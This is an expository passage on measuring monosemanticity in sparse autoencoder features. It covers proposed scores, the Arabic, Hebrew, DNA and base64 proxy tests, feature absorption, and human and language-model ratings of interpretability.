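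Whether such a feature counts as monosemantic depends on how much weight weak activations get. Suppose a feature fires at strength 9 on 10 tokens in the expected context and at strength 1 on 90 other tokens. Its specificity is 10% if all active tokens count equally, 50% if they count in proportion to strength, and 100% if only strengths above 5 count.

A good argument for weighting activations by strength in the one-layer model is that a feature's effect on next-token scores is roughly proportional to its activation. Some weak activations may also occur because the feature's learned direction is slightly inaccurate, so unrelated underlying features interfere with it.

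Anyone who discounts weak activations when judging whether a learned feature is monosemantic should do the same for neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, found that neurons in a much larger language model have most of their influence when they fire strongly, and that short descriptions of them are also most accurate at those activations.

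### Why any set of inputs can have a single name

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to make a point about prediction. Something is grue if people examine it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if they do not and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green".

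The same trick works on polysemantic neurons. If we define a "catcar" as anything that is a cat face or a car front, then a neuron that fires on both detects one concept. A speaker who started with "catcar" could define a cat as a living catcar, so we can't rule out "catcar" just because we define it by joining two concepts with "or".

Similarity alone can't rule out such names. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that any two things have countless properties in common, so similarity alone can't explain why some categories seem coherent. They thought people's theories about the world determine which properties matter. Tigges and colleagues cite Murphy and Medin when they point out that seemingly unrelated responses may share a regularity. Cammarata's suggestion that cats and cars share a V shape is an attempt to find one.

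Some definitions of monosemanticity use words like "natural" or "good" to exclude catcars, but provide no test for identifying them. Jermyn and colleagues wrote in 2022 of neurons that correspond to "natural" features of the input. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a "monosemanticity assumption" that is difficult to state precisely, but is roughly that every variable a network represents has a single meaning in a good description.

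One possible test is whether a description predicts which new inputs the neuron will fire on. This rules out names invented after the fact that only list inputs someone has already seen. It doesn't rule out "catcar", which correctly predicts that the neuron will fire on new pictures of cats and of cars.

Another option is to fix the vocabulary of concepts before examining the features. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared learned features with HowNet, a database of concepts that experts have broken down into basic units of meaning. A small subset of the features matched a complete unit, but more often several features from different layers together represented one unit. Combinations of features also picked out meanings that the experts' annotations had missed but that, on inspection, fitted the units. So a fixed vocabulary excludes catcars,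 but it may also exclude categories that the network uses.

The most promising test is whether the rest of the network processes the inputs as one kind of thing. The cat-and-car neuron serves two purposes if later neurons consistently combine it with others to tell cats from cars. If nothing later separates them, "catcar" is a single concept in the network, however odd it seems to people. Tigges and colleagues do something like this by tracing which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later ones use its output, then grouping the patterns they find. This takes much more work than reading examples, and somebody still has to decide how different two patterns must be to count as separate.

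The test is also less useful for a one-layer transformer, which has no later MLP layer that could process the cases differently. An observer can only judge whether the next tokens the feature makes more likely belong together, which raises the original question again.

### Scores that use labelled concepts

Since 2025 several groups have proposed numerical scores for monosemanticity. Each score has a definition of the word built into its formula.

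| Score | A unit scores high if | Needs | Built for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) | it identifies a concept by itself and no other unit does | labelled texts | language models |
| Jensen–Shannon score | its activations differ clearly between concepts | labelled texts | language models |
| MonoSemanticity Score (MS) | the images that activate it resemble one another | a separate image encoder | image models |
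| Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) | the images that activate it also activate the same other features | only the autoencoder's activations | image models |

For the FMS, Härle and colleagues train decision trees to separate texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, using learned features as inputs. Let a₀ be the accuracy of the best single feature, and a₁ the accuracy of the best one left after removing it. Then

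- local score = 2(a₀ − a₁)
- global score = 1 − (average gain in accuracy over a₀ from using more features)
- FMS = a₀ × (local score + global score) / 2

For an autoencoder trained on the language model Llama 3, a₀ was 0.75, the local score 0.10 and the global score 0.79. That gives 0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79) / 2, or about 0.33. The published figure is 0.34, presumably calculated from unrounded numbers. The local score implies that a₁ was 0.70, so another feature was almost as good as the best one.

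A feature can have a low FMS without being polysemantic. If two identical features both identify a concept perfectly, a₀ and a₁ are both 1, the local score is 0, the global score is 1, and the FMS is only 0.5. A polysemantic feature can also have a high FMS. For example, a feature that fires on both toxic comments and Korean text could get a perfect score for toxicity if all the test comments are in English.

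Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, look at how strongly a unit fires for each of k labelled concepts. With H for entropy in bits, and M for the average of the k distributions of activations, the score is

D = √( (H(M) − average H of the k distributions) / log₂ k )

Suppose a unit always has strength 1 on sports news and strength 5 on business news. M then has an entropy of one bit and the separate distributions have zero entropy, so D = 1. The unit counts as perfectly monosemantic even though it responds to both topics, because its strength identifies the topic. If its strength were 5 on both, D would be 0, even if the unit represented news in general.

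On a dataset with 14 topics, the average score in the language model Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.405 without an autoencoder to 0.621 with about 16,000 learned features and 0.680 with about 65,000. It also rose on the other four datasets. These gains are harder to interpret because a unit whose activations all come from one concept automatically scores 1, so a feature that fires on just one text in the dataset would count as perfect. Sparse features are much more likely than dense units to benefit from this rule.

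The baseline also consists of coordinates of the model's hidden state rather than the MLP neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied, so the result supports their comparison only indirectly.

### Scores that do without labels

Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the MS. A separate network, the encoder, turns each image into a vector, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of the vectors for images n and m. The unit's activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are aₙ. The score is a weighted average over all pairs of different images:

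MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Take a unit with activation 1 on two pictures of koalas, 0.5 on a picture of a car, and 0 on everything else. If the koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the car, then MS = (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Without the car, MS would be 0.9.

The score agrees fairly well with human judgement. In a study with 71 participants and 1,000 questions, people chose the set of images with the higher MS as the more monosemantic in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was only 56.6% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

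In each layer tested of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the best coordinate scored just 0.01, while the best learned features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Part of this gap probably comes from the rescaling. A coordinate that takes both positive and negative values has a rescaled activation of around 0.5 on a typical image, so nearly every image counts towards its score. Even if its highest values picked out koalas perfectly, its MS would be close to the average similarity of all images. A learned feature is zero on most images, so those images don't count towards its score.

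The MS score also depends on the encoder. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average similarity between images was 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.07 with DINOv3, and the MS values followed the same order. This follows from the formula, since a unit that fires on random images has an expected score of about the average similarity, or roughly 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. In the koala example, an encoder that gave similarities of 0.95 and 0.55 instead of 0.9 and 0.1 would raise the score from 0.5 to 0.75 without any change in the unit. Scores from different encoders are therefore not comparable. Pach and colleagues' main results use DINOv2, which is related to DINOv3, the encoder with the least inflation of the three.

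Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found a way to compute the same score in one pass through the data, which cut the time for 65,536 images from about 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds and made the score fast enough to use as a training objective. After such training, a high MS is no longer independent evidence of monosemanticity, so their results for class purity are more informative. Class purity is the share of a feature's activating images that belong to its most common labelled class. In the best case, it rose from 0.152 to 0.723.

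Filus and Pokuciński designed the TMS to avoid outside encoders. They describe each image by the set of learned features that are active on it, meaning above their average activation in training. For two images with sets B and C, the overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

|B ∩ C| / |B ∪ C|

A feature's TMS is the average overlap between pairs of images on which it is active. The idea is that a feature for bird wings will tend to occur with beaks and feathers, whereas a polysemantic feature will occur with a wider variety of things.

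The TMS rests on the assumption that a single concept appears in similar surroundings. If a wing feature is active on one image with {wing, beak, feathers} and on another with {wing, engine, runway}, the overlap is 1/5, although "wing" is arguably one concept. Duplicate features raise the TMS and lower the FMS. With ten copies of the wing feature in the dictionary, the same two images would have an overlap of 10/14, or 0.71.

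The TMS and MS mostly agree when the encoder is DINOv3, with correlations across features between 0.50 and 0.93 depending on the autoencoder. For CLIP, the correlations range from 0.22 to 0.90. Filus and Pokuciński also deleted the feature most relevant to each image class and measured how much a classifier's accuracy fell. Autoencoders with a higher average TMS showed larger drops, but the MS predicted the drops better for two of the three models.

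It is unclear how well either score would work for text. Pach and colleagues note that an image can be understood by itself, while a word often needs context to have a clear meaning. A feature for the word "the" would also activate in very different contexts.

Hu and colleagues test for a weaker property using only geometry. They apply a condition from compressed sensing. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than 1/(2K − 1), combinations of up to K features can't be mistaken for one another. For 50 active features, the limit is about 0.01. They argue that features must be distinguishable in this way to be monosemantic, and they found that dictionaries closer to meeting the condition had features with clearer meanings. But a "catcar" direction could easily meet the condition, and features that overlap more than the limit allows may still be distinguishable.

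Scoring a whole dictionary also requires choosing how to weight its features, and a plain average weights them all equally. Zhang and Wang found that the ten most frequently firing features typically account for 7.8% of all activation, in dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features. Across hundreds of autoencoders, the features with the largest share of activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. A plain average can therefore make a dictionary look more monosemantic than the features that contribute most to its reconstructions are.

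## Four features tested against computed definitions

A short program can detect some contexts, so nobody has to judge what a feature's examples have in common. Bricken and colleagues used such programs to test four features from dictionary A/1. One responds to Arabic script, one to Hebrew script, one to DNA sequences such as CCTGGTACTGTACG, and one to base64 strings such as the video code at the end of a YouTube address. These tests are the strongest evidence in *Towards Monosemanticity* because they depend least on anyone's reading of the examples. For instance, the Unicode standard had defined which characters count as Arabic script long before the autoencoder was trained.

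### How the proxies work

Each program, which Bricken and colleagues call a proxy, gives a string of tokens s the score

log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

P(s) estimates how likely the string is in the whole dataset, and P(s | context) estimates how likely it is within the context. A positive score means the string is more likely in the context than in general. The score uses log-likelihoods because features have a nearly linear effect on the logits of possible next tokens, so training favors features that track log-likelihoods. A feature can also respond to earlier tokens, so the program tries several strings that end at the current token and keeps the highest score.

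The program estimates P(s) by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in s. The base64 proxy treats a base64 string as random, with probability 1/64 for each of the 64 permitted characters and 10⁻¹⁰ for any other. Suppose "Qg" makes up one token in a million. Its probability as random base64 is 1/64², or about 244 times that frequency, so its score is ln 244 ≈ 5.5. If "the" makes up 3% of tokens, its score is about −9, even though all three letters are valid base64 characters.

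The DNA proxy does the same with four characters, A, T, C and G, at probability 1/4 each. The token "CAT" would score highly even in a headline about pets, so this proxy scores only groups of at least two tokens.

The Arabic and Hebrew proxies use Bayes' rule. For Arabic,

P(s | Arabic) / P(s) = P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)

The program sets P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in s belongs to a Unicode block for Arabic script, and to 10⁻¹⁰ if any character does not. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of training tokens, so a purely Arabic string scores ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6, and a string with any other character scores about −16. For tokens that contain only part of a character, the program uses the fraction of the token's occurrences that are in Arabic script.

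These rules can err in both directions. Spaces and newlines count as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. A partial character that belongs to Arabic script only 1% of the time scores about 2, because 1% is well above 0.13%, so with a cut-off at zero it counts as Arabic wherever it occurs.

### The Arabic-script feature

Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which feature A/1/3450 is active, about 620 times its share of all tokens. The percentage rises from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at activations above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so a weak activation is still good evidence of Arabic script, but three quarters of the weakest activations are on tokens that the proxy doesn't classify as Arabic.

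Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a thesis that reprints the study, lists three possible explanations:

- The proxy is wrong about some tokens. In one example, the feature fires on a newline, which the proxy scores as non-Arabic.
- The transformer is unsure. If activation strength tracks its confidence that the text is Arabic, weak activations should often be wrong.
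- The dictionary is too small. Underlying features that have no learned feature of their own may appear as weak activations of many others.

The three explanations predict different kinds of extra tokens. If the proxy misses some Arabic text, the extra tokens should be inside Arabic passages. If the transformer cannot reliably distinguish Arabic from other text, they should be tokens that are easy to mistake for Arabic, such as pieces of characters from other scripts. If the dictionary is too small, they should be unrelated to Arabic, and a larger dictionary should have fewer of them. The learned feature itself is polysemantic only under the third explanation. The closest match to this feature in the second transformer is more specific at activations between 0 and 1, so at least some of the off-topic activity is probably avoidable.

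When activations are weighted by their strength, most of A/1/3450's activity comes from Arabic text, and Arabic script accounts for four fifths of all the tokens on which the feature fires. Some later features match their names less closely. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an essay about the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, argues that the well-known "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. The name describes only the feature's strongest activations.

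Sensitivity is lower. As a joint measure of specificity and sensitivity, Bricken and colleagues computed the correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy (counted as yes or no) over 40 million tokens, and got 0.74. If a feature is simply on or off and the context is rare, this correlation is roughly

√(specificity × sensitivity)

With a specificity of 81%, a correlation of 0.74 would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. This is a rough estimate, because the correlation is calculated from activation strengths. A feature that fired on exactly the right tokens, but at strength 1 on half of them and strength 3 on the rest, would have a correlation of only 0.89.

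### Gaps that other features cover

Other features fire on some of the tokens that A/1/3450 misses. In a random sample of text, A/1/3450 did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another Arabic-script feature, A/1/3134, fired on exactly those instances. When a character takes up two tokens, A/1/3450 typically fires only on the second, and A/1/3399 fires on the first.

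Bricken and colleagues interpret this as several features together representing Arabic script. That makes sense for split characters, because the token that follows the first half of a character differs from the one that follows the second half. It is also plausible for "al-", since a definite article limits what can follow.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a less favourable interpretation, using another context that a program can check, the first letter of a token. One learned feature for the language model Gemma-2-2B seems to detect tokens starting with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires instead, and its direction includes a component for "starts with S". The paper calls this absorption. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component, ablating the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect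 on the model's ability to name the first letter.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption, much as it produced the combined feature for red squares described earlier. "Short" always starts with S, so one feature that represents both the word and its first letter incurs a smaller penalty than two separate features. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, the learned feature for 0 stopped firing whenever 1 was present.

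"Al-" could also be a case of absorption, since every "al-" in Arabic script is also Arabic script. One could test this by removing the general Arabic component from A/1/3134 and checking whether the feature still makes Arabic tokens more likely. Neither interpretation affects the specificity of A/1/3450. But under absorption, "Arabic script" would be a misleading description, because the exceptions would depend on which narrower features the autoencoder happened to learn. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, describes such features as "gerrymandered".

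### DNA, Hebrew and base64

The other three features have the same kind of profile as the Arabic one, but their correlations with their proxies vary widely.

| Context | Feature | Correlation with proxy | Main explanation for the shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA | A/1/2937 | 0.80 | the proxy is too narrow |
| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | 0.74 | other features cover the gaps |
| Hebrew script | A/1/416 | 0.55 | another feature covers part of the context |
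| base64 | A/1/2357 | 0.38 | the proxy is too broad |

All ten randomly chosen examples with a DNA feature activation above 6 were DNA sequences. At lower activations, the feature often fired where the proxy did not. Bricken and colleagues looked at random examples at four activation levels, including zero, and found that in all but two of the disagreements, the text was DNA that the proxy missed. The proxy misses "TGG AGT", for instance, because of the space. In one case the proxy fired and the feature didn't, but the feature began to fire on the next token. The feature can miss the first few tokens of a sequence, and by the end of a long one it is the only active feature in the dictionary.

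The Hebrew feature fires weakly on other non-Latin scripts. Some of its strong activations also fall outside the proxy, and these seem to be mostly spaces and punctuation. A second feature fires on the token that begins most Hebrew characters and predicts the rest of the character. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this second feature explains some of the first one's shortfall in sensitivity, but they don't say how much.

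The base64 feature's correlation of 0.38 would correspond to specificity × sensitivity of only about 0.14 for an on-off feature. The feature seems quite specific, so most of the shortfall must come from tokens that the proxy counts as base64 but that don't activate the feature. Bricken and colleagues think this is mostly because the proxy is too broad. Their example is hexadecimal strings, whose characters (0–9 and A–F) are all valid in base64, so "7F" scores the same as "Qg" if the two tokens are equally rare. The dictionary has a separate feature for hexadecimal. But A/1/2357 also doesn't activate on single digits within real base64 strings, and that isn't a flaw in the proxy.

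### When it is fair to blame the proxy

If a feature disagrees with its proxy, either could be wrong. Always blaming the proxy would make the hypothesis impossible to refute. A correction to the proxy is fair if someone who had never seen the feature would accept it and the corrected proxy does better on new text.

"TGG AGT" passes the first part easily, because biologists often write DNA in groups of three. The newline in an Arabic passage and the exclusion of hexadecimal from base64 also pass easily. The second part requires rewriting the proxy and recomputing the correlation. If the proxy's breadth is the main problem, excluding hexadecimal and any other strings it wrongly accepts should raise the correlation substantially from 0.38. Until someone does that, the base64 case relies on people's reading of examples almost as much as an ordinary feature does.

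One of the DNA corrections is more questionable. The feature fires on the characters '- in "5'-TCT", a standard way of marking the end of a DNA strand. These characters are not DNA, but DNA normally follows them. Counting this as a success changes the hypothesis from "this is DNA" to "this is DNA, or DNA comes next", so fewer of the feature's activations can count as errors. The change is reasonable only because separate evidence supports it: ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed.

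Checking only the disagreements can also bias the result, because it misses cases where the feature and the proxy make the same mistake. The grid of DNA examples avoids this by including cases where the two agree.

The same ambiguity affects any test based on a description, since a missed activation can mean either a bad description or a bad feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided it by not using descriptions. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Of 1,347 Gemma-2-2B features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages.

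Human raters judged 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. So a minority of features that look interpretable do have real gaps, which a faulty description doesn't explain. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries.

### Effects on the model's predictions

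Bricken and colleagues tested how the features affect the model's output as well as when they fire. A feature's logit weights measure how much it raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. To compute them, the team multiplied the feature's direction by the weights that lead from the MLP layer to the model's output, using a linear approximation for a normalisation step in between, and then shifted the results to make the median zero.

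Most tokens have a logit weight near zero for the Arabic feature, but a small, separate group has much higher weights. This group consists of Arabic characters and tokens that help spell them. The Hebrew feature has a similar group, and the top tokens for the DNA feature are all combinations of nucleotides, such as AGT and GCC. The base64 feature has a more gradual transition between low and high weights. Bricken and colleagues point out that "fr" can be part of a base64 string but is also an abbreviation for French, so raising its score sharply is less justified.

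Logit weights could exaggerate a feature's importance. The weights may be too small to matter at normal activations, or the feature may fire only where other features have already made the same tokens very unlikely. Ablation tests this on real text. The team ran the transformer up to the MLP layer and replaced each activation vector x with

x − fᵢ(x)·dᵢ

which removes feature i and leaves everything else in place, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. They then ran the rest of the model. In the passages they show, removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens and better at predicting punctuation that other scripts also use. The effects were larger where the feature had been more active.

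The third test activates features instead of ablating them. The team gave the model the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", held the Arabic feature at its highest observed activation, and let the model continue. It produced Arabic script instead of more numbers. Doing the same with the base64 feature produced base64 text. The test shows that the Arabic feature can cause Arabic output, but the ablations are better evidence that it does so in ordinary text, because an activation this high is very unnatural in a list of numbers.

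The autoencoder's training did not use the model's predictions, so these tests could have shown that the feature only responded to Arabic input and that the rest of the model did not use it.

The tests of a feature's effects on the output are only partly independent of the activation results. Training shaped the transformer's activations to be useful for prediction, and Arabic text usually follows Arabic text. Many directions that separate Arabic from other text would therefore probably raise the scores of Arabic tokens. One likely example is the average activation vector on Arabic tokens minus the average on all tokens, which can be found without a sparse autoencoder. The tests also overlap with each other. A feature's effects in this model are almost linear and all pass through the same output weights, so ablation and sampling mainly confirm that the logit weights are large enough to matter.

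### Looking for a neuron that does the same job

The autoencoder might simply have rediscovered a good neuron. Bricken and colleagues looked for one in three ways.

The first search was for neurons with Arabic script in any of the 20 examples that activated them most strongly. It found only one such neuron, with one example in Arabic, 18 in English and one in Cyrillic.

The feature's direction is somewhat concentrated but far from a single neuron. Of its 512 coefficients, one per neuron, 27 have a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three largest in magnitude are all negative. A single neuron would have one coefficient of 1 and the rest 0, while a direction spread evenly over all 512 neurons would have coefficients of about 0.04 in magnitude.

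A feature whose direction is spread across many neurons could still closely match one neuron's activity, because the contributions of several neurons might cancel. So the team also searched for the neuron whose activations correlate most with each feature's. For both the Arabic and the Hebrew feature, this is neuron 489, discussed earlier, although its correlation with the Hebrew feature is only 0.1. The closest match to the base64 feature has a correlation of 0.18 and also responds to code, HTML and parts of web addresses. DNA makes up a tiny share of what activates the neuron closest to the DNA feature.

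This is convincing evidence that no single neuron does the same job as any of the four features. It doesn't rule out that a small group of neurons does, though Neel Nanda's replication, summarised in a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, suggests that small groups are rarely enough. In Nanda's dictionary, 4% of the features were well explained by a single neuron, another 4% by two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread across more.

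The comparison also favours the autoencoder, because the team started with contexts that have a clean learned feature and then looked for matching neurons. Starting with the cleanest neurons and looking for matching features might give a different impression. Members of the team had earlier found a base64 neuron in a model with a different activation function, so a model can have a base64 neuron even though this transformer does not.

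### What four chosen features can prove

Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked these features to be easy to analyse. That doesn't weaken an existence claim, which needs only one good example. The Arabic feature is one, because it is highly specific at strong activations, affects predictions in the expected way, and has no equivalent among the neurons. The DNA feature is about as good, and has a higher correlation with its proxy. These features show that a sparse autoencoder can extract features from a language model that are far more monosemantic than the neurons that represent the same contexts.

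These four features are very little evidence of how common such features are. They make up about 0.1% of the 3,636 features that remain in A/1 after excluding dead and extremely rare ones, and they were not chosen at random. Contexts that are easy for a program to define may also be easy for an autoencoder to learn. For example, a token's characters are usually enough to identify Arabic script, and Arabic rarely mixes with other text. Bricken and colleagues give text about fantasy games as an example of a context with no simple proxy. A feature for it would have to combine evidence from many ordinary words that also appear in other contexts.

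Even contexts defined by characters don't always produce clean features. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments on first letters, no autoencoder matched a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same activations with the correct answers. The first-letter features tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity when few features were active per token, and the reverse when many were active. The "starts with S" feature had an F1 score, which combines the two measures, of 0.81 out of 1.

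Later work has extended computed tests beyond a few chosen examples. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of how closely a feature is tied to one language, which is possible because the language of a text is easy to label. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores every learned feature for specificity and sensitivity against the underlying feature it matches best. It can do this because its data are artificial, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. For most features of a real language model, no program can supply the correct answer, so someone has to read the examples.

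## How people and language models rate the typical feature

Bricken and colleagues measured how interpretable a typical feature is in two ways. A team member rated a random sample of features and neurons by hand, and Claude 2, Anthropic's language model, took a prediction test on a larger number of them. Features scored well above neurons on both. Human ratings are slow and subjective, but the team did not have "any metric we trust more than human judgment of interpretability".

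### The human ratings

Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, did all the rating, using a rubric he had written with a colleague, Nick Turner. He did not know which units were features and which were neurons. The team divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them, so that units would not be judged only by their strongest activations. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, or about 2.5 per unit.

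The rubric has six steps. The rater first forms an interpretation of the unit from the tokens it fires on at all strengths and the next tokens it makes more likely, then gives five ratings. Suppose a feature fires on units of measurement in recipes, such as "cup" and "tbsp". At high strengths it occasionally fires on something else, such as the "cup" in a football report. At low strengths more than half of the tokens it fires on are unrelated to recipes. Most of the next tokens it makes more likely are ingredients, and its effect on the few that don't fit is clearly smaller.

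| Rating | Scale | Strong interval | Weak interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fit of the tokens it fires on | 0–5 | 4 | 2 |
| Fit of the next tokens it favours | 0–3 | 2 | 2 |
| Gap in effect size between favoured tokens that fit and those that don't | 0–1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 0–14 | 13 | 11 |

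The scales add up to 15, but the maximum score is 14. A feature can get the point for a gap only if some of its favoured tokens don't fit, and in that case it can't get the full 3 for how well its favoured tokens fit.

The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, but called that cut-off very subjective.

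The cut-off is also lenient, because only 5 of the 14 points depend on the tokens in the interval. If Jermyn gave the other ratings once per feature, an interval that didn't fit the interpretation at all could still score 9. A score of 12 is more convincing, since it requires at least 3 out of 5 for the tokens. As with the Arabic feature, strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones.

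The rubric allows only one interpretation per neuron, so a neuron that responds to four unrelated but clear things could score 0. This is reasonable in a test of monosemanticity, but a score of 0 does not necessarily mean that a neuron is incomprehensible.

### Predicting activations from a description

The test for Claude adapted a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had published earlier in 2023, in which one language model explains the neurons of another. Claude first reads 49 short examples, with the feature's activations marked, and writes a brief description of the feature. In a new conversation, Claude sees only the description and 60 new examples of nine tokens each, and predicts an activation from 0 to 9 for each of the 540 tokens.

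| Type of example | For writing the description | For the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest activation interval | 10 | 6 |
| Twelve other intervals, two from each | 24 | 24 |
| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| The feature's top tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 60 |

The last type of example makes the test harder. If a feature fires on "the" in writing about machine learning, these examples contain "the" in other kinds of text, so a description that mentions only the word will lead to many wrong predictions. Bills and colleagues had used a mixture of the strongest activations and random text. For a feature that rarely fires, this mixture mainly tests whether the description can separate strong activations from zero.

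The automated interpretability score is the Spearman correlation between Claude's predicted activations and the true ones, which compares their rank orders. It is 1 if the orders match and around 0 if they are unrelated. When Claude predicted the same value for every token, usually zero, the correlation was undefined and the team recorded a score of 0.

Claude predicted activations significantly better for features than for neurons. Claude sometimes failed to mark where its description began and ended, so its whole chain of reasoning went into the test and could reveal particular tokens. This doesn't explain the features' higher scores, because it happened more often for neurons (19%) than for features (13%) and didn't significantly change the scores. A high score still doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the transformer learned, because features from a transformer with shuffled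 weights had an even higher median score.

In a second test, Claude used the same descriptions to judge which of 100 tokens could plausibly come next after the feature fired. Fifty were random, and the other 50 ranked roughly 10th to 60th among the tokens the feature favoured most. Claude's accuracy averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons (medians 74% and 53%), compared with 50% for guessing.

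This is only a weak check on whether a feature's inputs and outputs fit together, because Claude had seen the ten most favoured tokens when it wrote the description. It could have done well by generalising from those tokens without using the activations.

### Importance scoring

Only 10 of the 60 test examples are random text, whereas in ordinary text a feature is nearly always off. Bricken and colleagues therefore also computed importance scores, which correct for the selection of examples. A token from random text gets a weight of 1. A token from an activation interval gets a weight of

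(share of all tokens on which the feature fires) × (share of those activations that fall in the interval)

A feature typically fires on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens. For a feature that fires on one in 10,000, the 450 selected tokens have a combined weight of at most 0.045, while the 90 random tokens have a combined weight of 90. One false alarm on a random token therefore counts at least 22 times as much as all the selected tokens combined.

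Suppose a description lets Claude identify every activation of this feature but also causes false alarms on 1% of other tokens. A million tokens would produce 100 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, for a correlation of about 0.10 by the same approximation as for the Arabic feature's proxy. A much narrower description that finds only 20 of the 100 activations, with no false alarms, would get 0.45. Importance scoring therefore rewards predicting zero almost everywhere. False alarms affect neurons' scores less, because neurons fired on average on 46% of the tokens in the random examples. At the same 1% false alarm rate, the correlation for such a neuron would still be about 0.99.

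With these weights, many features scored close to zero, while neurons' scores changed relatively little. Bricken and colleagues call importance scoring the principled correction, but they based their main comparison on the unweighted scores. That choice is defensible because the weighted scores depend so much on how often a unit fires. But the low weighted scores suggest that if someone used these descriptions to find a feature's activations in ordinary text, they would often pick mostly wrong tokens.

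### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The original test, now called simulation, is expensive because a model has to predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed cheaper tests that treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier:

- In detection, a model reads the description and a passage, and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage.
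- In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked. The model decides whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature fires or on random ones.

Scoring 100,000 features with the open model Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $590 for detection and $680 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 passages. The human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so the two cheaper tests agree with people about as well as simulation does. Learned features again scored much higher than neurons.

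In their comparisons of descriptions, half of the passages activate the feature, however rare it is. This avoids the collapse that importance scoring causes, but it also hides false alarms. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that a judge using descriptions of features from a small Llama model found 64% of the active examples, and that 85% of the examples it picked were active. If half the examples were active, the judge wrongly picked about 11% of the inactive ones. At those rates, fewer than 1 in 100 of its picks would be correct for a feature that is active in one example in a thousand.

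Some features get low scores because their effects are simpler than their causes. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in the model Gemma 2 9B that makes words about reputation more likely but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. They tested such features by amplifying them and checking whether a description fitted the text the model then produced. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test than those with high scores. A low score on the usual tests is therefore only weak evidence that a feature is polysemantic.

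Newer models have mostly replaced older ones in this procedure. As of June 2026, *SAEExplainer* (2026) still treats Neuronpedia as the state of the art. Neuronpedia is a public website of feature descriptions based on the method of Bills and colleagues. The site's default descriptions come from GPT-4o-mini, and some better ones from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Whether another rater would agree

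Only Jermyn scored the 412 intervals, so it is unknown how closely a second rater would have agreed with him. Blinding reduces the risk that his expectations influenced the scores but probably doesn't eliminate it, because a neuron that fires on almost half of all tokens looks different from a feature that rarely fires.

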